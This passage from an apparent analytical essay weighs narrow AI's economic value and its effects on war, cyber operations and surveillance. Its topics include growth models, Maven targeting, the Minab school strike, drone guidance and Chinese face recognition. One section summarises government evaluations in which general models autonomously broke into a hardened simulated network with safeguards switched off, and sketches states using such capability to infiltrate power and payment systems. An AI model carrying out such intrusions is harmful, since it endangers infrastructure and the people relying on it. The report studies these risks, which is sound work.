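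| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.5, inputs idle | σ = 0.5, inputs move | σ = 0.3, inputs idle | σ = 0.3, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +2% | +4% | +1% | +3% |
| 5% | +5% | +11% | +2% | +8% |
| 50% | +100% | +300% | +35% | +169% |

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which almost always find values below one. They also point to computers, whose share of US business income rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if other tasks were limiting output.

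Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so it roughly matches the 2% row of the table. Jones and Tonetti also consider a much larger change, in which AI makes all the work that people now do at a computer free. They put this work at half of all labour, or a third of GDP, and find that output would rise by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar result from a later essay by Jones, in which replacing half of all inputs produces a 19% gain. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2.

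Both results assume that displaced workers stay idle. If they could move to any of the remaining tasks, including those that machines do now, and do them equally well, the gain from freeing a third of GDP would be about 78%. If they could move only to tasks that people do now, it would be about 48%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the estimate of less than a fifth is a better guide to the first few years than to the long run.

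### How many small gains add up

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output that extra labour and capital do not explain.

They estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Machines account for about 35% of costs, so this adds about 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, slightly more than the actual total of 1.2%. If no more tasks had been automated, the tasks already automated would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of total costs, and better machines would have added almost nothing to growth.

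Most of the machines that contributed to economic growth were narrow. A combine harvester only harvests grain, and a welding robot in a car factory cannot do accounting. Computers are an exception, although most programs have one purpose. No single machine did much for national growth, but a steady supply of new ones for new tasks seems to have produced most of it. This is the best economic argument for narrow AI, and it favours many tools for different jobs over one extraordinary tool.

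The 87% estimate is shaky. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. If tasks were actually automated half as fast, the machines' advantage over people almost disappears. The result also depends on σ. At 0.1, the lost growth falls to 57%, and at 0.5 it rises to 134%, which means that productivity would have fallen. In February, an earlier version of the work put automation's contribution at about half of past growth, according to Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*.

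### Two forecasts

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation helps researchers find new ideas, and those ideas lead to better machines and more automation. They run the model at two speeds.

If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth will rise from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 will be 13% higher than with steady growth.

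In the model, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the result means that nothing in the model limits growth once machines do everything. The authors call their numbers preliminary. By May, Jones (2026) had raised the 2040 figure to 13% in the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

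A few tasks that are hard to automate make a large difference to output in the long run. If machines did 95% of the work for free and people always had to do the other 5%, output would be about 3.6 times higher with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, before counting any gain from moving workers to the remaining tasks. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia at night. A narrow system could help with parts of these jobs but seems unlikely to do any of them alone.

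### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, compares two extreme scenarios without predicting either. In "Tool World", AI consists of narrow, specialised systems that help people but never replace them. In "Agent World", AI can do any job at least as well as a person and can copy itself.

The worlds differ in how they produce goods:

- **Tool World:** *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *L*)^(1−α)
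- **Agent World:** *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*L* + ω*N*))^(1−α)

*K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology, and *L* is the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI workers, and each does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. Sytsma sets α at 0.35.

Tools and agents also affect research differently. Tools make each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, AI researchers join the human ones, and each AI researcher produces as many ideas as 1 to 20 people. More research raises *A*, although new ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows.

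Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, choosing the uncertain values at random each time. Without AI, the economy grew by 1.8% a year. It grew by an average of 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The average gap was 3.8 percentage points, but a few runs with explosive growth pulled it up, and the median gap was only 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times as large. In about 2% of runs Tool World came out slightly ahead, usually because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

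Most of the gap between Agent World and Tool World follows from the assumptions. If there were as many AI workers as human ones, each as productive as a person, the labour supply in Agent World would double and output would rise by 57% before any new inventions. In Tool World the same systems would add nothing directly, because the number of AI workers, *N*, does not appear in the equation. Tools can raise output only by helping researchers, and the number of researchers can grow only as fast as society trains people. Sytsma calls the faster growth of Agent World "unsurprising" for this reason.

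The 0.2 points that tools add are therefore a poor estimate of what narrow AI is worth. Tool World excludes narrow AI that replaces workers, such as a Waymo car that does a driver's whole job or a factory robot with a camera that replaces a human inspector. Sytsma combines two separate restrictions, one on how general AI is and one on whether it can replace workers. Jones and Tonetti's history suggests that the second restriction limits growth more, since they trace most past growth to specialised machines taking over tasks from people.

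Agent World also makes favorable assumptions about agents. Its AI workers can replace people in every task, so the only remaining weak links are ordinary capital and the increasing difficulty of research. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them smoothly. The result depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma's highest value is a thousand times the lowest, and there is no direct evidence for any value in the range. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of earlier models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise expect a dramatic effect on growth if machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines.

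The comparison matters for Aguirre's claim that people could give up AGI and lose little. Sytsma calculates that the safety and other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for its smaller economy until 2045. The lower figure is for planners who are very averse to risk. The sum is enormous, but Sytsma considers it a fairly modest price if it prevents a catastrophe. The price would rise after 2045 if Agent World kept growing faster.

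### Other estimates

Acemoglu expects AI to take over very little work completely and to add little to growth. Jones and Tonetti cite his 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over a decade, AI would raise productivity by about 1% on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% on theirs.

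Estimates like these depend on how many tasks firms can profitably give to AI and how much they save on each. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that the evidence on savings comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, so savings on complex work may be smaller. Both estimates also cover AI as a whole, including general models, so neither gives a separate value for narrow systems.

*AI and Scale* (2026) examines one narrow technology, computer vision, which lets software recognise what is in an image. Training a vision system for a job costs about the same whether it will inspect a thousand parts or a million, so large firms gain more from it. The paper projects that by 2035 computer vision will have reached 23% of American firms, and that those firms will employ 60% of workers. If this is right, a narrow tool could spread through most of the economy and still favour firms that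 are already large.

### Replies from critics

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to Jones and Tonetti's assumption that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies gain most from automating whatever is holding them back, so they will aim their research at these bottlenecks. This strengthens the case for narrow AI, because engineers will build a system for a single bottleneck if removing it is worth billions. The argument is weaker where the bottleneck is a law, a shortage of land or a customer who wants to deal with a person.

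Coey also points out that the model does not separately represent AI that improves AI, or digital workers that a company can create by buying more computers. Either would weaken the main constraint on growth, the slow improvement of human labour. But both depend on fairly general AI, so they are mainly reasons to expect more from agents than from narrow tools.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The blogger predicts that robots will match people at general labour around the end of this decade. After that, the remaining weak links would be constraints such as energy supply, and the slow improvement of human workers would no longer matter much. The disagreement is more about dates than economics, because the blogger expects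 the same model to produce fast growth if automation comes that early.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, because their argument does not require AI to do everything. In their simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes explosive within six years. Better software speeds up research in other fields, and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough.

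Their result suggests that software research could matter far more than its share of the economy implies. Most narrow tools lack this feedback, since a better chess engine or face-recognition system does not help anyone build the next one. A system that could do all software research would need to plan experiments, read papers and write many kinds of code, so it would probably be a general model in a limited role.

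### Revenue, benefits and growth

A narrow system's economic value can mean the revenue its owner earns, the benefit users get beyond the price they pay, or the growth in what the whole economy produces. The benefit to users can be large even if the product is free. A system can create a lot of one kind of value and little of another, as advertising software, driverless taxis and AlphaFold show.

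Software that chooses which advertisement to show each person is probably the most profitable use of narrow AI so far. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024. That figure overstates what the software is worth, because Meta would still sell advertisements if it chose them with cruder methods. It overstates the software's contribution to economic growth even more. If an advertisement persuades someone to buy one brand of shoes instead of another, Meta gets paid but the economy makes no more shoes. Users may benefit from more relevant advertisements and free services, but they may also spend more time on the app than they would like.

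Meta keeps so much of the money because it also controls access to the audience. Jones observes that the scarce parts of a process earn high returns, while the abundant parts become cheap. A rival with equally good ranking software but no users would have little to sell. Unlike Meta, the firms that made computers abundant sold their machines to everyone, and computers' share of income fell.

Unlike ranking software, a driverless taxi directly replaces a worker, but the direct revenue is still small on a national scale. A fleet giving half a million rides a week at $20 each would take in about $520 million a year, less than 0.002% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. The company would still have to pay for the cars, electricity, cleaning and staff who help when a car gets stuck. If drivers' pay made up half the cost of a ride and nothing else became cheaper, removing the driver could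 at most halve the cost.

Passengers could gain more than these sums suggest, for example from safer rides. Much of this gain would not show up in GDP growth, which could even fall slightly because safer rides mean less spending on repairs and hospital treatment. But Jones expects wages to fall in jobs where AI takes over every task, and gives Uber drivers as his example. Radiologists have done better so far. There are more of them, with higher pay, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Jones thinks this is because reading scans is only part of their job, so software that helps with it makes the rest of their work more valuable.

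Jones uses the slow arrival of driverless cars as an example of weak links. The cars could already handle most driving, but the few hardest situations on the road delayed them.

AlphaFold earned Google DeepMind little directly, because anyone can look up its predictions for free, but it hugely increased the number of protein structures available to researchers. In 2022 the company released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Scientists had worked out fewer than 200,000 by experiment over several decades. Predictions are less reliable than measurements, so the two numbers are not fully comparable, but the cost of getting a usable structure fell sharply.

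Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them and how strong the bottlenecks are. AlphaFold is very good at one task, finding protein structures, but medicine as a whole did not speed up a thousandfold. If finding structures made up 10% of the cost of a research programme and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were one half, making that task free would raise the programme's output by 11%, or by 23% if the freed money and staff could all move to other work. A drug company still has to find a molecule that works, show that it is safe and test it on patients. In his 2025 talk *AI and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones suggests that AI could help here too by designing experiments and choosing which to run next, though somebody would still have to run them.

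Even so, GDP may be the wrong measure for AlphaFold. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that better health will matter more than AI's effect on growth. If a structure prediction leads to a cheap drug that adds five healthy years to millions of lives, the drug's sales will reflect only a small part of its value.

### Why harm can arrive sooner

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". Large benefits require improving nearly every link in the chain, whereas breaking a single link can stop the whole process. The space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, although thousands of other parts worked.

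In this production function, expanding a task can raise output much less than cutting it back lowers output. Suppose a task makes up 5% of costs, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and everything else is fixed. Doing ten times as much of the task raises total output by 4.7%, while doing a tenth as much cuts it by 31%. With σ at 0.3, the gain is about 2% and the loss about 65%. In both cases, output falls to zero if the task stops completely.

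Real losses would usually be smaller, because firms keep stocks, switch suppliers and repair what is broken. A payment system that fails for a day does far less harm than one that fails for a year. But the loss could also be larger than the formula predicts. Jones and Tonetti chose their value of σ to explain decades of gradual change, so it may be a poor guide to a sudden shock. In the first hours of a failure, firms have fewer ways to manage without the missing task than they would over decades.

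Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which a criminal might use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In this context he also mentions Mythos, a general model that Anthropic restricted because of its hacking skill. The economic gain from such a skill would be small at first, because writing software is a small part of the economy, but the damage depends on what else stops working when the software fails.

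However, an attack also has weak links. Someone who wants to release a new virus must design it, obtain materials, grow it and spread it, and a program that designs viruses does only the first of these jobs. A hacker can do much more of the work on a computer. Jones's asymmetry is therefore most worrying where one capability covers nearly the whole attack and many other activities depend on the target.

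## Whether narrow strength changes the balance in war and cyber operations

A military attack is also a chain of tasks: finding the target, deciding to strike it, getting a weapon there and checking the result. AI now does some of these much faster than people can, but whether that changes who wins depends on the remaining tasks and on how soon the other side catches up.

### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the US military's main targeting software. It puts data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports on one screen. According to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Maven suggested targets for the 2026 war on Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds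 that officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and that the software helps them work out which munitions and how much fuel to use. US rules require a person to approve every target, so Maven is formally a tool.

Project Maven is only partly a narrow system, because it serves one role but includes a general model that scans and summarises documents. At the start of the war this model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon was already replacing because of a dispute over limits on its use. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports, citing a government legal brief, that Maven also uses Grok. If the military can swap one general model for another, its data and weapons probably matter more than the choice of model.

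The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and the total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said that AI tools could turn work that used to take hours or even days into seconds, though Albergotti puts it at minutes.

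Neither figure is a measurement, and both describe only the planning of the operation. The number of strikes doesn't isolate the software's contribution either. Before the war, the two militaries had spent "thousands of hours" building target lists, and American planners had been preparing for a conflict with Iran for decades. The pace fell after the first day and averaged about 430 targets a day over the month. Maven probably helped a great deal, but so did years of preparation and a very large supply of aircraft and missiles.

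### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances by early 2016, and that it had a play area by 2017.

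The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most accounts of the cause come from unnamed officials. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed analysts, who they said had probably put the compound on a target list long before the war and then missed the changes in the images. They also said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this site was fixed and already known. An internet search could have revealed the school.

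Later reports gave software a larger role in the Minab school strike. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's inquiry found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Some analysts had noticed that the site had changed, but the main targeting database still listed it as military. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus thinks a person made the final decision. CNN's sources said that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

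Most of these accounts are compatible. The record was wrong before any software processed it, and the software may then have passed the mistake to reviewers who had too little time to catch it. An average of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and although many reviewers worked in parallel, each additional target still needed someone's attention. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions.

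### What faster targeting achieved

The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son succeeded him, and nearly nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. According to O'Connor, Cooper had told the White House by July that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

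Maven sped up the choice and planning of strikes, but a longer list of targets does not solve the harder problem of working out which strikes, if any, would make Iran's government give in. The British defenders of Crete had a similar problem in 1941, when excellent information about the German plan could not make up for their other weaknesses.

Two people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that it reduced Iran's ability to hit back, which would be a military gain even in a war without a clear winner. Perhaps no air campaign could have achieved American aims. Very fast targeting, backed by far greater air power, was not enough for a quick victory, though one war can't show how the same campaign would have gone without the software.

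Iran could not have matched this by copying the program, because it lacked the satellites, aircraft and missiles that made the program useful. American allies, however, can buy access to it. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract in November for five years' access at about $300 million. That is about $60 million a year, far less than the cost of the forces the software is used to direct.

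### Guided drones in Ukraine

Drone guidance is a better test of narrow AI because the software can do only one job. Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera and an explosive, and a pilot steers them by radio. Jamming can cut the link, and the signal often fails when the drone drops behind trees or buildings near its target. With AI guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen, and a vision program on the drone tracks it and steers the drone over the final stretch.

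Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need five to ten ordinary drones for each hit, but fewer than two with autonomous navigation. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and units may save their autonomous drones for the conditions that suit them best. Even so, the gain looks large for the price. In 2025 the software company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit.

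Russia soon had similar systems. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, which could search for and select targets by itself. It used an American Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made computer. This is close to Horowitz's first scenario, in which military AI develops from civilian technology and early leads don't last long.

Both armies also found a way around jamming that needs no AI. Some drones trail a thin optical fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Russia was using them widely by late 2024, and Ukraine was building its own in large numbers by 2025. The fibre limits a drone's range and can snag, but it gives an army without good guidance software another option. Nets over roads and interceptor drones work against attacking drones regardless of how they are guided.

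Ukraine was slow to adopt AI-enhanced drones at first, even though it was fighting for survival. By Bondar's figures, it bought about 10,000 of them in 2024, when its factories made around two million drones of all kinds. Drones of every type have made movement near the front very dangerous, which has helped defenders more than attackers.

Ukraine's most dramatic drone attack depended less on AI than on smuggling the drones close to their targets. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service hid drones in lorries, had them driven close to air bases deep inside Russia, and attacked the bombers parked there. The service said that it used 117 drones, that some continued under AI control when they lost their signal, and that the attack hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. Either figure would be a serious loss, but the operation took a year and a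 half to prepare, and Russia can now search lorries near its bases.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Some of those bombers could carry nuclear weapons. A nuclear power deters attack by ensuring that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. It relies mainly on submarines and mobile missile launchers because they are hard to find. An enemy that could find and destroy them all could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. That would be a decisive strategic advantage, and it might come from a narrow system that only recognised launchers and submarines.

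States protect their weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate missiles had undermined hardening and that better sensors were undermining concealment. AI strengthens their case about concealment. Satellites, drones and underwater microphones collect far more data than analysts can examine, and software can search all of it for the shape of a launcher or the faint sound of a submarine.

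A launcher can move after an attacker finds it. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could get 30 kilometres away in that time, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead destroyed every launcher within four kilometres, the attacker would need at least 56 warheads to cover that area. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which reduces the area to cover, and missiles from a nearby submarine would arrive sooner. A state that could track launchers continuously and redirect missiles in flight would need far fewer warheads, but its satellites and communications would have to keep working throughout the attack.

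False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million ordinary lorries. A program that spots 99% of the launchers and mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher would produce 99 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. Analysts could dismiss many of the false ones with a second look, so the defender would build decoys that pass a second look. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may help the hider as much as the searcher, because the hider can use it to plan deception.

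Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and most radio signals, and light does not travel far through it, so navies mainly listen for submarines. AI can pick out a weaker sound from the background noise, but it can't recover a sound that never reached a microphone. If a navy loses track of a submarine moving quietly at 10 kilometres an hour, a day later the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometres. The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same time. With five at sea and a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others, the chance of locating all five is only 59%. Missing even one could be catastrophic, because a single American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each.

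Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reached a similar conclusion in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs. They doubt that AI will soon let a state escape retaliation, because the state would have to disable almost an entire arsenal at once, and its rivals would keep adapting. An attacker could also never rehearse such a strike against the real target. Maven's users had a database that was wrong about a building that had not moved, and the attack went ahead anyway. In a nuclear first strike, a few such errors could leave the target with enough weapons to destroy several of the attacker's cities.

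This reasoning applies better to large arsenals than to small ones. A country with a few dozen missiles and no submarines on patrol has much less room for error, and outsiders cannot know how good the best secret sensors are. Fear of detection could also do harm even without a breakthrough. A government that thinks its forces are becoming easier to find may build more warheads, or prepare to launch as soon as its radars show an attack, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

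### The Zero Energy test

In cyber operations, AI can do many more of the steps by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks and has models try to break into them without human help. Its hardest network so far, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute worked on it for five months with outside security experts. Earlier networks contained a weak route for the models to find, but the institute left none in this one.

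The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table uses figures from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
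| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute also saw both successful models carry out original security research, which no model had done in its earlier networks.

Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that both are general-purpose language models. Like Mythos Preview, they are therefore poor evidence of what a narrow hacking system could do.

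The conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies for public users, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The network was smaller than most company networks and had automated defences, but it had no security staff watching it, no cloud services and no real users. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network, but the runs don't measure the success rate against a live company whose staff can respond.

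The models also had no internet access or human guidance, so the tests did not test the limits of their abilities. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Separate tests had similar results. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

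The institute says its findings support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

Companies' leads have been short. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. By December, two newer OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network, Zero Energy. The institute had not yet tested other companies' models on it, so the results don't show how far ahead OpenAI is.

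### Attackers and defenders

A model that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders. Some developers have limited access to their strongest cyber models so that defenders can use them first, and software makers are now repairing flaws at record rates. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in one month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). When the article appeared in early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

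Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers used cheap open models, or closed ones accessed through illegal resellers, along with software that others had written for security testing. They did not need anything like GPT-6.2 Astra, because they exploited only known weaknesses, which so many organisations had left unfixed.

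Fixing software flaws lags behind finding them, partly because a fix takes several steps. After a researcher or an AI model finds a flaw, the software's maker has to confirm it and write a repair, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install the repair. AI can considerably speed up confirming flaws and writing repairs, but installation may require a hospital to take a system out of service, or a factory to replace a machine whose maker no longer supports it. Until then, attackers can use the published repair to locate the flaw.

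Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks AI currently favours attackers for a related reason. In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Chismon cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker can let an agent try almost anything. A bank that gave an agent the same freedom to change its payment systems might cause the failure it was trying to prevent, so managers, lawyers and customers all have a say.

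Defenders could still prevail in the long run, because a flaw they remove is gone for every attacker. If models find most of the serious flaws in widely used software within a few years, attackers may have fewer left to exploit. The dangerous period is before those repairs reach everyone. The NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without much changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). That would still endanger small councils and clinics that have escaped attack only because attackers lacked the time.

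### How large the advantages are

None of these cases shows a decisive strategic advantage. Only the ability to find a large nuclear state's hidden forces would clearly give a rival such an advantage over it, and the public evidence suggests nobody is close to that. Maven strengthened the United States, which already had overwhelming air superiority, and Iran kept fighting. Drone guidance gave its first users a lead that lasted only months.

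Cyber capability comes closest to giving a state a major advantage. A model can do nearly all of an intrusion for a few hundred dollars. Many other activities depend on the computers it attacks, so Jones's point about the harm from one broken link applies most strongly here. A state whose model was ahead by a few months could use that time to break quietly into many power and payment systems, then disrupt them all at once in a crisis. It would keep that advantage after rivals obtained equally good models, as long as the victims had not found the intruders.

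The Zero Energy test does not show that a model could do this. People monitor the networks it would have to enter, and staying hidden for months takes a different skill from getting in. If weaker open models keep improving, the larger problem may be that thousands of groups can each do moderate damage. That would be a serious danger, but it would not give any one group much power over the others.

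## Surveillance and persuasion as means of political control

Besides using AI against a rival's forces or computers, a government can use it on its own citizens, to find out who opposes it or to change what they believe. Face-recognition software is clearly narrow AI, since it only matches a face in an image with a record. By contrast, nearly all the persuasive chatbots that researchers have tested are general models used in a limited role.

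### How unrest leads to purchases

The most detailed study of surveillance AI concerns China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The economists matched the contracts with 9,267 episodes of local unrest, such as protests and threats of boycotts, from a worldwide database of news reports.

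Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

A local recession might cause both protests and a change in police spending, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but which police budgets cannot influence. They used 18 measures, such as rain, thunder and wind, to predict unrest in each prefecture when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest caused by the weather also led to more purchases, with a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather can also damage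 the local economy, but the result hardly changed when they accounted for local income and government revenue.

### Whether the purchases reduce unrest

Police buy the most face-recognition software where they expect unrest, so simply comparing prefectures could make it look as if the software caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest increased in different prefectures when the weather favoured it. The effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller where police had one standard deviation more face-recognition contracts, and less than half as large where they had a similarly large combination of software and high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no clear difference.

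The estimate is a quarter, but the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. Good administration could also explain the result, if well-run prefectures both buy more technology and have fewer protests. But face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that the effect came from police use. Allowing for police hiring also barely changed the result. Prefectures that bought a lot of software may still have been harsher in ways that don't appear in contracts.

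After buying the software, police forces hired fewer people, and more of the recruits went into desk jobs rather than patrols. A government that needs fewer officers depends less on their willingness to obey, so the software may strengthen its hold on power even if the number of protests stays the same. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

### What the suppliers gained

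The contracts also made the suppliers more productive. Within two years of its first security contract from a prefecture with above-average unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some were for shops and other commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues think the money and the access to police data may both have helped. They found no sign that companies without contracts lost out. They describe a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, which lead to better products, which make the government harder to challenge.

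A company's chance of starting to export roughly tripled after such a contract, though exports were rare, with 176 deals among 7,837 companies. A companion paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It did not find this pattern in imports of American AI. These are correlations, and a government that imports cameras during a crisis is probably tightening control in other ways too.

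More than a thousand Chinese companies won at least one security contract. If one had refused to sell, a police department could probably have found another, so suppliers had little leverage over their customers. The police gained power over citizens even though the market was fairly open.

### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

Persuading people could be a cheaper way to keep power than watching them. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that AI could become much better at persuasion before anyone builds AGI. Its examples include software that tests political messages, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots that argue for a cause, and "coaches" that tell someone what to say next. None of these tools needs the full range of human abilities. They could also learn from millions of conversations, whereas earlier propagandists got slow, unreliable evidence of what worked.

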